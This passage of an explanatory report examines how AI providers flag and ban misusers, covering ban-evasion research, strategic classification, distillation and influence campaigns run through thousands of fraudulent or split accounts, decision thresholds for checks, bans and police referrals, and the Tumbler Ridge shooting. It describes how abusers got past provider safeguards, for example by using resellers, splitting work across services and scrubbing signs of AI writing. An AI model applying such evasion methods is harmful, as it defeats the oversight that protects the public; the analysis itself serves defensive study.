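A provider can reduce this intrusion by removing names and showing reviewers only some of an account's sessions, although misuse spread over many sessions would then be harder to recognise. It can also sample suspicious-looking accounts more heavily and weight the results to correct for this. If it reads one in ten of the suspicious accounts and one in a thousand of the others, each case from the first group counts as ten and each from the second as a thousand. This finds more cases for the same amount of reading, but one unexpected case among the ordinary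 accounts can double the estimate. Screening the sample with a language model first would mean that no human reads most people's sessions, but any misuse the model failed to detect would be missed.

Staff can test the detectors without reading anyone's conversations by opening accounts and attempting misuse themselves. If they split 50 ransomware projects into pieces and the provider flags five, they can directly estimate that it catches 10% of such attempts. But the estimate only applies to methods the staff thought of, and it doesn't show how many real users try them. To find that out, somebody has to look at real accounts, and the provider can't do that for business customers whose conversations it doesn't keep.

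## How do banned users and organised abusers adapt?

A banned person can often return to a service through another account, which is called ban evasion. This makes early prediction harder because a returning abuser looks like a newcomer in the provider's records. People who expect to be judged on their first sessions can also behave differently in them.

### Who comes back to Wikipedia

Niverthi, Verma and Kumar (2022), in *Characterizing, Detecting, and Predicting Online Ban Evasion*, began with Wikipedia's records of sockpuppets, which are accounts that one person secretly runs alongside others. They searched each person's accounts for pairs in which the second account (the "child") opened after moderators had banned the first (the "parent"). They kept only each person's earliest pair so that a few very persistent people wouldn't dominate the data, which left 8,551 pairs.

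People who later evaded a ban had been less blatant than other banned users. Their banned accounts typically lasted 18 days and made 15 edits, compared with four hours and three edits for malicious users who weren't known to have returned. They also swore less and had fewer obscene usernames. Half of them returned within about five days.

The researchers compared each true pair with false pairs, each made up of the same parent and an unrelated banned account from about the same time as the child. In this table, overlap is the number of items the two accounts share divided by the number that appear in either.

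| Trait | True pairs | False pairs |
|---|---:|---:|
| Overlap in pages edited | 0.12 | 0.0001 |
| Overlap in the words of edit comments | 0.08 | 0.01 |
| Overlap in the words added to pages | 0.118 | 0.046 |
| Distance between usernames (0 means identical) | 0.86 | 0.91 |

The pages a person edits are by far the clearest link between their accounts. Usernames hardly help, and writing style was only slightly more alike in accounts run by the same person than in accounts run by different people.

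Niverthi and colleagues then trained classifiers for three stages. When moderators ban an account, the first predicts whether its owner will come back. Its AUC is 0.78, mostly because of the account's editing history. The second distinguishes a returning user from a benign newcomer after a new account's first three edits, with an AUC of 0.85. The third distinguishes a returning user from other malicious users once the new account has been reported for abuse, with an AUC of 0.90.

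They also tested whether a classifier could find a child's parent among about 50 candidates. It ranked the true parent in the top five in 99% of cases. Its mean reciprocal rank (the average of 1 divided by the true parent's position) was 0.97, where 1 would mean the parent always came first.

These are good results, but a real service has a harder job. The matching test started with an account known to belong to a returning user, and the right parent was always on the list. A service has to compare every newcomer with every banned account. If each comparison has a 0.1% chance of a false match, independently of the others, then an innocent newcomer compared with 1,000 banned accounts has a

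1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

chance of matching at least one.

The data also include only people whom moderators caught a second time. Niverthi and colleagues cite a Reddit statistic that moderators identify only 10% of ban evaders. Wikipedia's moderators probably relied on some of the same clues as the classifiers, such as a new account's interest in an old dispute. Anyone who came back with different interests and a different style would be less likely to appear in the data.

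Ban evasion could also have affected the news-site study. Cheng and colleagues tracked accounts rather than people, so a banned user who registered again would have counted as a newcomer. Some of the patterns their classifier learned from newcomers may have come from banned users who had returned to continue old disputes.

### What abusers change and what they keep

About 32% of the child accounts lasted longer than their parent accounts. Their owners swore slightly less than before and chose usernames less like their old ones, which seem to have been easy changes to make. But they returned to the same pages even more than the people whom moderators caught sooner, apparently because those pages were why they had come back.

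The theory of strategic classification describes this choice. Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015), in *Strategic Classification*, model a game in which one side publishes a classifier and the other side, knowing how it works, decides whether to change its features. A person whose real features are *x* presents whatever features *y* maximise

*f*(*y*) − *c*(*x*, *y*).

Here *f*(*y*) is 1 if the classifier accepts the person and −1 if it rejects them, and *c*(*x*, *y*) is the cost of changing from *x* to *y*. Acceptance is worth 2 more than rejection, so a rejected person changes only if the cost is below 2. Hardt and colleagues give the example of a school that admits pupils partly by the number of books in their homes, because that number predicts success. Books are cheap, so parents could buy books that nobody reads, and the number would stop predicting success.

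Suppose a banned editor returns to Wikipedia to keep attacking the article about a former employer. If a classifier rejects the new account because of its username, the editor can easily choose another. If it detects swearing, the editor will probably stop swearing, though that might be harder. If it detects edits to that article, the editor could avoid detection only by leaving the article alone. Attacking it is the whole reason for coming back, so the editor keeps editing it and the classifier still works.

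A service should prefer signals that abusers can't change without giving up what they want. Niverthi and colleagues left usernames out of their classifiers because people can easily change them. Hardt and colleagues tested their approach on spam reviews from Apontador, a Brazilian social network. A spammer who removes a link to malware, for example, makes the message pointless. Their classifier was more accurate than a standard one even when spammers gamed the system only slightly.

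Changing text used to take a fair amount of effort, but it no longer does. *PETGEN* (He, Ahamad and Kumar, 2021) showed that machine-written text can mislead classifiers of malicious users on data from Yelp and Wikipedia. Language models have become much better since then, so writing style probably links accounts less reliably now than it did in the Wikipedia data.

Keeping the classifier secret helps for a while, but Hardt and colleagues note that secrets leak and that outsiders can learn a lot about a classifier from which cases it rejects. Abusers also follow public discussion. OpenAI reported in October 2025 that a scam network had asked ChatGPT to remove em dashes from its messages, after months of online talk that they were a sign of AI writing.

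Another option is to check what people claim. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti (2026), in *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever*, add checks and penalties to the model. If a check exposes a false claim with probability *p*, and a person who is caught loses Δ, then faking no longer pays once

*p* × Δ ≥ the gain from faking.

In one example, a loan applicant gains 0.4 by inventing assets instead of qualifying honestly, and loses 2 if caught. Catching one fake in five is enough to deter the applicant. If the loss were only 0.1, even catching every fake would not be enough. A provider is in nearly the same position when the people it bans can return a minute later.

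Checking also sometimes leads a company to accuse honest people. For this reason, Ebrahimi and Franceschetti find that the best amount of checking is just enough to deter faking. They also find that a company that isn't harmed by its false accusations will prefer harsh penalties and few checks, while lighter penalties and more checks are better for society.

### How honest newcomers pay for free accounts

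Free accounts also harm honest people. Friedman and Resnick (2001), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, describe an online support group for parents of premature babies where someone calling herself a 15-year-old girl deceived members for months. The group then started asking members to prove that they were such parents, and the suspicion put some newcomers off.

Friedman and Resnick show why this kind of suspicion is hard to avoid. In their model, members of a large community meet in random pairs. If both cooperate, each gets a payoff of 1. If one cheats, the cheat gets 2 and the other loses 1, and if both cheat, both get nothing. When names are permanent, everyone can punish a cheat in the next round, so cheating leaves a player worse off. But if players can change their names freely, a cheat can come back as a newcomer.

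Cooperation can survive if newcomers have to "pay their dues". Established members cheat newcomers often enough that starting again under a new name costs as much as cheating gained. This is unfair to honest newcomers, but Friedman and Resnick prove that no other stable arrangement produces substantially more cooperation, provided that people sometimes make mistakes or act out of malice. If a share α of the members leaves each round and newcomers replace them, the average payoff per round is about

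1 − α/(2 − α).

It would be 1 if everyone always cooperated. It is about 0.95 with 10% turnover and about 0.89 with 20%, so free names do the most harm where many people are new.

On an AI service, the dues might be low usage limits, a waiting period or an identity check. They may be even more wasteful than in the model, because other customers gain little when a provider restricts a new one. In the model, an established member gains half of what a newcomer loses. Anyone who uses a stolen account or buys an old one also avoids the dues.

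Friedman and Resnick consider charging for each new account, but a fee high enough to deter wealthy abusers would exclude poorer honest users. They prefer an identifier that each person can obtain only once per community. A trusted organisation would check who the person is and certify the identifier, using cryptography so that it could not learn which identifier it had certified. A banned person could then not return with a new account, even if the ban was a mistake, but their name would stay private.

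### One operation with thousands of accounts

An account reveals even less about the person behind it when the abuse is organised. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes three campaigns that the company attributes to the Chinese AI developers DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. Distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, is common and legitimate, but Anthropic forbids competitors to use Claude for it and doesn't sell access in China. The campaigns generated more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, an average of about 670 per account.

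Many of the prompts could have come from any customer. In Anthropic's example, a prompt tells Claude to act as an expert data analyst and base its insights on real data. Nothing in that prompt would justify a classifier flagging it. But the purpose became much clearer when variations of it arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts, all aimed at one narrow ability.

Anthropic linked the accounts in each campaign mostly through evidence other than the text of their requests. Accounts in the DeepSeek campaign shared payment methods and sent synchronised traffic. Moonshot's accounts used several routes to the model, which made them harder to recognise as a group, but their request metadata matched the public profiles of senior staff. Anthropic also used network addresses and, in some cases, reports from other companies that had seen the same people. It detected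 the MiniMax campaign while the campaign was still running. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

Anthropic competes with these companies, and outsiders can't check its attributions. But the evidence that the accounts were coordinated doesn't depend on who was behind them.

Banning the accounts one at a time achieved little, because another account replaced each one Anthropic banned. The developers bought access through resellers, and one reseller's network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once. The network also mixed the developers' requests with those of unrelated customers, so a single account's history could look like the work of several unconnected people.

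Suppose a forecast catches 70% of abusive accounts from their first sessions, and an operator opens five. If the forecast catches or misses each account independently, the operator keeps at least one with a probability of

1 − 0.7⁵ ≈ 83%.

If the provider can link the five accounts, catching any one of them exposes the rest. The whole group then escapes only if the forecast misses all five, and the probability of that is 0.3⁵, or about 0.2%. This improvement comes entirely from the links, because the forecast is equally accurate with or without them. But if the provider wrongly links people who share an office network, a mistake about one person's account can spread to everyone else's.

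### Operators who return or go elsewhere

OpenAI has also seen banned operators come back. In October 2024, it exposed an influence operation called Stop News, which originated in Russia and ran websites posing as news outlets in Africa and Britain. A year later, OpenAI reported banning new accounts working for the same operation. The operators now made few images, which had been unusually prominent in the first campaign, and mostly wrote text, including scripts for short news videos. A classifier trained on the 2024 accounts might have relied on behaviour that the new accounts rarely showed.

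The operators also divided their work among several companies' models. They had ChatGPT write a script in Russian, split it into two-sentence pieces, and turn each piece into a prompt for what appeared to be another company's video generator. OpenAI could see the script but not the video, and the other company presumably saw only the video prompts.

Operators can also divide work among several accounts at one company. OpenAI found a group of Korean-language accounts that appeared to be developing malware. Each account had its own job, such as adapting a browser extension or setting up a private network, and an honest programmer could have been doing either of these. Many of the accounts were active in the same narrow periods.

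A forecast based on one account's first sessions will often miss banned users who return and operators who divide their work. A returning user's new account has no record, and its first requests may differ from those that led to the last ban. When operators divide their work, the evidence needed may be in another account or at another company, in which case more sessions from the same account won't provide it.

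Companies can sometimes use outside information to link accounts to abuse elsewhere. In one case, someone had registered a ChatGPT account with an email address that had reportedly also been used to send phishing messages. In another, Anthropic published details of an influence operation it had stopped, and OpenAI used them to connect the operation to a group that OpenAI had banned the year before.

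Sharing information between companies can't help if the abuser's next model runs on their own computers. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a banned user, linked to Chinese law enforcement, who had asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign to discredit the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi. The model refused. About two weeks later, the user asked it to polish a progress report on the campaign, which had apparently gone ahead without ChatGPT's help. The user's reports also mentioned locally run models, which no provider could monitor or ban anyone from using, and OpenAI learned of this only because the user kept returning to ChatGPT for editing.

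### A ban as lost time

A ban can slow someone down even if it can't keep them out. Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025) try to measure how much in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*. A safety case is a structured argument that a system's risk stays below a stated level. Theirs concerns a hypothetical AI company and "novice" attackers with little expertise and less than $30,000, who spend at least two weeks on an attempt to cause large-scale harm.

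Testers try to get harmful answers past an AI company's safeguards while the company records how long it takes. Banning them would make them spend much of the test opening new accounts, so the company just tells them when it would have banned them and adds time to their recorded time. A second team works out how much to add by trying to get new accounts despite identity checks. Experts then adjust the figure to account for illegal methods that the testers can't use.

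The added time goes into a model of the attacker's chances. Let *Q* be the number of harmful requests a person makes per day when nothing gets in the way, so that *r* requests take *r*/*Q* days. Let *E*(*r*) be the extra time that the safeguards add. Then

*p*(with safeguards, after *r*/*Q* + *E*(*r*) days) = *p*(without safeguards, after *r*/*Q* days),

where *p* is the chance that the attempt succeeds. The attacker can still reach the same chance of success, but it takes longer. The risk falls because some people give up first.

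Suppose someone needs 40 harmful answers and can use two a day, so the project takes 20 days without safeguards. They will give up if it takes more than 30 days. The provider bans each account after a certain number of harmful answers, and the person then has to get another account before continuing.

| Harmful answers before each ban | Replacement accounts needed | Total time if a new account takes 10 minutes | Total time if a new account takes 3 days |
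|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 40 | 0 | 20 days | 20 days |
| 5 | 7 | 20 days and 1 hour | 41 days |
| 2 | 19 | 20 days and 3 hours | 77 days |

If replacing an account takes ten minutes, even a very good detector adds only about three hours of work for this person. If it takes three days, either of the faster detectors is enough to make the person give up. A ban after every five answers is enough once a new account takes more than about 1.4 days to get, and a ban after every two is enough at about half a day. Earlier detection increases the number of accounts an abuser needs, so how well it deters abuse depends on how hard each account is to get.

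The example assumes that the person gets one account at a time and has no alternative. A reseller with thousands of accounts in stock can replace a banned one immediately, and someone with a good enough alternative can switch to it after the first ban. Clymer and colleagues' model covers only novices, so it also excludes organised groups.

Bans don't delay someone who gets everything they need before the first ban, as in the top row. Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that this kind of argument is hard to make when a few requests can cause serious harm. Making accounts harder to get also hurts people banned by mistake, who face the same three-day wait as the attacker.

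### Trolls need an audience, but AI misusers need an output

Trolls usually want an audience, and a forum ban takes it away. To get it back with a new account, a troll has to post in public, where readers and moderators may recognise the old behaviour. Moving to another site can mean losing the audience. Niverthi and colleagues cite research on people who joined Gab, another social network, after Twitter banned them. They became more active there but had smaller audiences.

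Someone who misuses an AI service usually wants an output, such as a working program or a convincing email, which they keep even if they are banned. If one answer was enough, they have no reason to return, so the provider has no second account to link to the first.

Other misusers have to keep coming back. A company copying a model needs millions of answers, and a scam or influence operation needs new messages every day. Their repeated use gives the provider more chances to find links between their accounts. Individuals sometimes return too, as the Tumbler Ridge attacker did with a second ChatGPT account. But the best-documented cases mostly involve operators who kept using the services, so they are a poor guide to how often someone gets a single harmful answer and leaves.

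## What should follow from a flag that may be wrong?

How sure an AI provider needs to be about a flag depends on what it plans to do. Delaying an innocent person's answer by a few seconds does almost no damage, so it is acceptable to be wrong about most of the people delayed. That error rate would be unacceptable for bans, and even more so for calls to the police.

### When a response is worth its mistakes

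Let *p* be the probability that the owner of a flagged account will misuse the service. Let *a* be what a response costs an innocent user, and *h* the harm that the response averts if the user really is a misuser. Acting on the flag averts *ph* of harm on average and costs innocent people (1 − *p*)*a*. The provider should act if

*ph* > (1 − *p*)*a*, which rearranges to *p* > *a*/(*a* + *h*).

Doctors can use the same reasoning to decide whether to treat someone whose diagnosis is uncertain.

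Nobody has published real values for *a* and *h*, so the numbers here are invented. Suppose an extra safety check does 1 unit of harm to an innocent user and prevents 200 units of harm from a misuser. Its threshold is 1/201, or about 0.5%. If a ban does 500 units of harm to an innocent user and prevents 1,000 from a misuser, its threshold is 500/1,500, or about 33%.

If five of 1,000 flagged accounts belong to misusers, checking all of them does 995 units of harm to innocent users and prevents 1,000 units, so it is just worthwhile. Banning all of them does 497,500 units of harm to innocent users and prevents 5,000.

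The classifier with a recall of 0.70 and a false positive rate of 0.22 had a precision of 9.8% at CNN's ban rate. At that precision, its flags would justify a check but not a ban. At a base rate of 0.1%, its precision was 0.32%, which is too low to justify even a check.

The ban threshold rises once a milder response is available. A ban harms an innocent user by 499 units more than a check does, and prevents 800 units more harm when the flag is right, so it is the better choice only if *p* exceeds 499/1,299, or about 38%. A provider that could only ban people or ignore them would start banning at 33%, even though a check would do more good at that probability.

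*h* is easy to get wrong because it measures the harm a ban averts, not the harm threatened. If half of the banned misusers immediately return with new accounts, the ban averts 500 units instead of 1,000, and its threshold rises to 50%. But if a ban might avert a million units of harm, the threshold drops to 0.05%, and the provider could ban about 2,000 innocent people for each misuser. A provider could justify almost any ban this way by imagining a bad enough disaster, so it should have to explain why the ban would prevent that disaster.

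### From a slower answer to a ban

In June 2026, OpenAI described additional safety checks that could delay an answer. Users could wait or retry with GPT-5.6 Luna, a faster and less capable model that didn't use these checks. OpenAI told users that seeing a notice didn't by itself mean the company had found a violation.

| Response | What an innocent user loses | How long it lasts | How to challenge it |
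|---|---|---|---|
| Extra safety checks | Time | No fixed period; new risky activity extends it | Contact support |
| Less capable model | Quality of the answer | One retry, if the user chooses it | Not needed |
| Blocked answer | The answer | That request | Narrow the request or contact support |
| Loss of access to cybersecurity models | Those models | Seven days | Ask support to restore access sooner |
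| Ban | The account | Lasting | Appeal |
| Police referral | Privacy, and possibly liberty | Up to the authorities | OpenAI describes no route |

The first three rows come from the June article, which OpenAI later rewrote. Pressing the thumbs-down button under a blocked answer sent feedback but didn't lift the account-level checks. To challenge repeated blocks, a user had to send support the exact message, the time, the model and a short description of the task. That is a lot of work for someone who has lost one answer, so these checks probably go wrong more often than complaints suggest.

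A service can also respond to warning signs by changing its answers. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026), OpenAI announced in October that if a user's recent chats suggested possible violence, ChatGPT would be more cautious with information that someone could misuse. Most innocent users lose very little from this and may never notice it.

Identity verification differs in that it gives the provider new evidence. The Trusted Access programme relies on such verification, and OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) presents the programme as a way to spare security professionals needless obstacles.

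Suppose a provider estimates a 10% chance that a flagged user is an intruder, and honest testers are 20 times as likely as intruders to have a verified employer. If this user has one, the odds that they are an intruder fall from 1 to 9 to 1 to 180, a probability of about 0.55%. Under the invented costs above, an extra check is still barely justified, but a ban clearly isn't.

OpenAI limits approval, though, to a particular person or service, project, model and product. Verifying an identity doesn't by itself unlock the specialist cybersecurity models, and approved users must still follow the usage policy. In a managed workspace, the approval covers only approved staff and workflows, so a security company can't pass its access on to its customers.

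A temporary loss of access to the specialist models can affect one user or, if the customer doesn't attach safety identifiers, the whole organisation, which makes *a* much larger. Suppose losing access for a week does 20 units of harm to each person, and the response averts 1,000 units. Cutting off one user is then worthwhile if the chance that the flag is right is above about 2%. Cutting off a company with 50 users does 1,000 units of harm, which raises the threshold to 50%.

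Human review reduces privacy somewhat, but it can prevent a worse mistake. OpenAI's reviewers decide whether flagged activity breaks the rules, whether the user may carry out an act of violence, and whether the case needs closer examination. If they find a bannable offence, the company aims to revoke access immediately. It tells no one but the user about most bans, even those for violence. Moon (2026) reports one exception in *OpenAI will start notifying parents if their teen has been kicked off*. OpenAI said in July that it would tell parents with linked accounts if their teenager had violated its rules on violence.

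Before OpenAI refers a case to the police as an "imminent and credible risk", staff investigate further and assess the risk using structured criteria, with help from mental health and behavioural experts in difficult cases.

A referral to the police can harm an innocent person far more than a ban can, but it may still require a lower probability because it can also prevent more harm, for example if the police take away a gun. If a referral does 5,000 units of harm to an innocent person and averts 20,000 when the flag is right, its threshold is 20%, below the ban's 33%. A provider that treats a referral as the next step after a ban could therefore wait too long.

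### What happened before the Tumbler Ridge shooting

In June 2025, OpenAI's automated system sent the Tumbler Ridge attacker's ChatGPT account to human reviewers. They had to decide whether the account broke the rules and whether to tell the police, according to a 26 February letter from OpenAI's vice president of global policy to Canada's AI minister (O'Leary, 2026). The company banned the account but did not refer it to the police.

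People disagree about how that decision was made. In later lawsuits, survivors alleged that the system had flagged the account for "gun violence activity and attack planning" and that company leaders vetoed the safety team's recommendation to refer it. The Straits Times' *OpenAI faces new lawsuits linked to Tumbler Ridge mass shooting* (2026) also reports that Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, denied that Chris Lehane, the executive whom the plaintiffs held responsible, had been involved. His denial does not rule out that someone else overruled the team.

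The attacker opened a second account. OpenAI had a system for recognising people who return after a ban for violent activity, but it missed her. The company found the second account only after her name became public, and then gave it to the police.

On 10 February 2026, at age 18, she killed her mother and stepbrother at home. She then went to her former school, where she killed five students and an educational assistant before killing herself. Another 27 people were injured.

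In the February letter, O’Leary wrote that OpenAI had made its referral criteria more flexible. A user no longer had to discuss the target, means and timing of an attack for the company to see a possible risk of imminent violence. Under the new criteria, OpenAI would have referred the account it banned in June. O’Leary also promised a direct contact for Canadian police, better detection of returning users and regular reviews of the thresholds for detecting violence.

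Sixteen days after the attack, O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had begun working with experts on the criteria "several months ago", so at least some of the work must have started before the attack. If the new criteria were already in use before 10 February, OpenAI could have applied them to cases it had closed, including this one. O'Leary doesn't mention any such review. Reviewing closed cases would be a sensible routine whenever a provider changes its criteria, since the old flags and the reviewers' notes may still exist.

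Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, apologised in April for not alerting the police. David Eby, the premier of British Columbia, called the apology "necessary, and yet grossly insufficient" (Turki, 2026, *OpenAI apologizes for not reporting Canada mass shooter*).

The ban correctly enforced OpenAI's rules but seems to have prevented very little harm. It may also have made the danger harder to see, because OpenAI didn't connect the new account to the old one. A provider therefore shouldn't treat a case as closed because it has banned someone, though this isn't a good reason to leave dangerous users' accounts open.

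### What hindsight hides

Calling the police now seems like the obvious choice, but only because we know about February, which reviewers in June 2025 did not. A rule that catches this account would catch others too. The number of others matters, and OpenAI hasn't published how many similar accounts it reviewed and didn't refer.

Suppose there were 500 such accounts in a year and one owner went on to kill, a probability of 0.2% per account. If each referral led to a short, polite visit that did 50 units of harm to an innocent person, referring all 500 would be worthwhile as long as the one useful referral prevented more than about 25,000 units of harm. If each led to an arrest that did 5,000 units of harm, the useful referral would have to prevent more than about 2.5 million. Whether to refer these accounts therefore depends largely on how the police respond to a weak warning, which the provider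 doesn't control.

Nobody can know whether a referral would have prevented this attack. The police would have had to find grounds to act and then act effectively, eight months before the shooting. We also know about this case because of how it ended. The public never hears about users who wrote similar things and then lost interest, and their conversations might look just as alarming in news coverage of a school shooting.

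In a court filing that became public on 7 December, OpenAI said in its defence that ChatGPT had refused the attacker's requests more than 1,800 times and recommended professional help more than 500 times (IT之家, *OpenAI申请驳回校园枪击案诉讼，称没有义务向警方预警*, 2026). These numbers suggest that the model often behaved as intended. But 1,800 refusals are also a very large amount of evidence about one person, and not only in hindsight, if OpenAI could link them. Their value as a warning depends on how many harmless users are refused as often, which outsiders don't know either.

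According to the same filing, she complained about the newer model and wrote that she would use a different AI tool, and her use of ChatGPT then fell by more than 90%. OpenAI offered this as evidence that its updates hadn't made violent content easier to get. It also shows how a safeguard can work on one service without preventing the harm, if the user switches to another.

### The lawsuits and new rules

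Victims and their families had brought 37 claims against OpenAI by September 2026, according to Global News' *Tumbler Ridge shooting survivors among 30 new plaintiffs suing OpenAI*. British Columbia sued on 21 September. It is seeking damages and a court order that would change how OpenAI handles conversations that could lead to violence, according to Bot Mutiny's *British Columbia Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over Tumbler Ridge School Shooting* (2026).

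OpenAI first argued that the victims' cases belonged in British Columbia because they raised questions about local policing, mental health treatment, gun regulation and schools. Weichel's *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits* (2026) describes dozens of motions making this argument. On 3 December the judge, Jacqueline Scott Corley, refused to keep the attacker's conversations entirely secret. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026) reports that she allowed only narrow redactions, for weapons instructions and references to third parties, and postponed a decision on the complete logs.

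In the filing made public four days later, OpenAI denied having the "special duty to warn" that a psychotherapist has when a patient seriously threatens an identifiable person. California's Supreme Court established a duty to protect such potential victims in *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976). A therapist usually knows the patient and can ask questions, while OpenAI's reviewers had a written record. But that record may contain things people wouldn't tell a therapist.

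The answer could change which mistakes companies make. If a provider owes nothing to the people its users attack, a missed warning does it little harm. If it can be liable for every missed warning but not for needless referrals, it has reason to refer almost everything to the police. OpenAI has made a similar argument about the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. The California court had not decided the matter by 8 December.

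In June, Canada's government proposed its own rules in Bill C-34, which would give chatbot companies a duty to act "responsibly" and require them to have crisis protocols for self-harm, suicide and violence. An advocate quoted in *Feds’ AI bill good ‘first step’* (The Canadian Press, 2026) thinks the bill's effect will depend on the details. In September, Prime Minister Mark Carney said that Parliament would address AI safety that autumn, but it wasn't clear whether he meant this bill (Karadeglija, 2026, *Parliament to address AI safety, Carney says after Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT reports*).

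### Who pays for wrong flags

Some innocent users are wrongly flagged more often than others. Security researchers are probably flagged more than most, since their honest work resembles an attack. OpenAI acknowledges that its checks may occasionally flag legitimate research or defensive work, and expects them to affect only a small portion of traffic. But that portion could still include much of the traffic from penetration testers. The cybersecurity probe described earlier was nearly ten times as likely to flag a benign session that resembled misuse as an ordinary coding session.

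Biologists are in a similar position. A question about how a virus spreads can come from a vaccine researcher or someone who wants to start an epidemic. In June, OpenAI invited eligible researchers at approved organisations to apply for trusted access in biology. That route doesn't seem to help a student, a retired scientist or a researcher at a small organisation that OpenAI hasn't approved. There appear to be no published figures on how often OpenAI's checks stop legitimate biological research.

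Travellers and people on shared networks can look suspicious without typing anything unusual. Logins from unexpected places or devices can trigger OpenAI's security alerts, and a university or a VPN can make many unrelated people appear to come from one address. False flags are probably more common among these users, but the evidence that they lose accounts this way is mostly anecdotal. Outsiders often can't tell whether location, nationality or something else caused a ban, as with the Russian users who lost access to Claude in October.

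The false positive rate for each of these groups, measured on accounts that people have checked, would be useful evidence, but providers don't seem to publish it. Successful appeals are a poor substitute, especially for slower checks or blocked answers, which many people will never bother to challenge.

The same response also harms some people more than others. Suppose a week without access does 20 units of harm to a hobbyist and 400 to a consultant in the middle of a client's emergency. If the response prevents 200 units of harm, the threshold is about 9% for the hobbyist and 67% for the consultant. OpenAI usually can't tell which kind of user it has flagged, so letting users quickly reach a person who can restore access may help more than a slightly better classifier.

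### What European law gives a flagged user

The EU's Digital Services Act gives users some protection, but much of it applies only to certain kinds of service. Article 17 covers hosting services, which store information at a user's request. If such a service restricts a user because their content is illegal or breaks its terms, it must give the user a specific explanation that includes the facts it relied on, the rule it applied, whether it used automated tools, and how to challenge the decision. This requirement doesn't apply to deceptive commercial content posted in high volumes, such as spam.

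A provider would have trouble writing such a notice for a ban based only on a forecast, because it could cite the account's resemblance to other accounts but no content that broke a rule.

Users have stronger rights on online platforms, which are hosting services that also spread users' information to the public. Article 20 gives users at least six months to complain free of charge. Qualified staff must supervise decisions on those complaints, which can't be purely automated. Article 21 lets users take a dispute to a certified outside body, which can't impose a binding settlement.

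Article 23 requires platforms to warn users before suspending them for frequently posting manifestly illegal content. Platforms must consider the share of a user's content that is illegal as well as the amount, so that heavy users aren't judged on the number of illegal posts alone. But the article doesn't create a right to a warning before every ban. Platforms can still enforce their own terms, though Article 14 requires them to do so proportionately.

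It is uncertain how much of this covers a private conversation with a chatbot. In the overview of its report, Anthropic doesn't list which parts of Claude.ai fall under the Act. Features that let people publish content look most like an online platform. A private chat doesn't spread anything to the public, so the rights in Articles 20, 21 and 23 probably don't apply to it. Article 17 would apply if storing the chat makes the service a host, which is more debatable.

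The answer also matters for police referrals. Article 18 requires hosting services to inform the authorities if they learn something that raises a suspicion of a crime threatening someone's life or safety. The crime need only be "likely to take place", which seems less demanding than OpenAI's "imminent and credible" standard. However, the Act's introductory text states that the Act gives hosts no legal basis for profiling users to identify possible crimes, so a host can't use Article 18 to justify a system that forecasts who will become violent.

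Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects on them. It applies to platforms and to AI services that handle the personal data of people in the EU, whether through an app or an API, but it protects individuals, not companies. There are exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still demand human intervention, give their side and contest the decision.

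An extra check that takes ten seconds is surely not significant enough. A ban might be, especially for someone who needs the account to earn a living, but it isn't settled whether losing access to a chatbot would be.

A provider also can't avoid Article 22 by having an employee approve whatever the software recommends. In 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal found that Uber had deactivated some drivers' accounts by automated decision, because the human involvement was little more than symbolic. The same year, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it. A misuse score that reviewers almost always follow could also count as an automated decision.

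### Can a forecast justify a penalty?

Supporters of early action can point out that a company can restore a wrongly banned user's account, but nobody can undo a shooting or the release of a virus. They can add that a company should need less proof to refuse someone a service than a court needs to punish them, and that banks already delay suspicious payments before anyone has proved fraud.

The objection to acting on a forecast is that it penalises people for what they have not done. Someone accused of asking for ransomware can deny asking or explain why they did, but someone flagged because their first sessions resemble those of past misusers can't dispute the resemblance or prove what they won't do next month. They may also change their mind. Some users who were later banned from the news sites began much like everyone else, so early behaviour doesn't determine how a person will behave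 later. A person banned before doing anything wrong also loses the chance to show that the forecast was mistaken.

The rule *p* > *a*/(*a* + *h*) can't settle this, because it lets a large enough benefit to some people outweigh any injustice to others. If the ban threshold is 38% and a group of accounts scores 40%, the rule recommends banning all of them, even though six in ten owners would never have misused the service. Increasing *a* to reflect the unfairness would raise the threshold, but the provider would still be trading injustice to some people against benefits to others, which many people think it has no right to do.

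The objection is convincing against bans but much weaker against checks. OpenAI already plans to limit practical weapons information for users it predicts are under 18, even if their chats contain no sign of violent intent. Rijo notes that the company hasn't promised to publish error rates for its age predictions. Some adults will be misclassified and lose answers they were entitled to, but they will keep their accounts, and nobody will have accused them of anything.

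A provider can usually wait for misconduct before banning a flagged account, and check its requests more closely in the meantime. Waiting is risky because a person may need only one harmful answer, but blocking that answer is a more direct remedy than banning everyone who might ask for it. A warning may also change what a user does next, as the Facebook study of deleted comments suggests, and a user banned on the first day has no chance to respond to one.

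Police referrals are a harder case, because they are meant to prevent something that hasn't happened. A referral should at least rest on what the person wrote, not on a resemblance to other accounts, so that investigators can test the claim and the person can answer it. A referral doesn't have to be a penalty if the police begin by asking questions, but for the Brazilian farmer it led to weeks in custody. A provider that refers someone should send the whole conversation, including the model's replies and anything that makes the threat look less serious.
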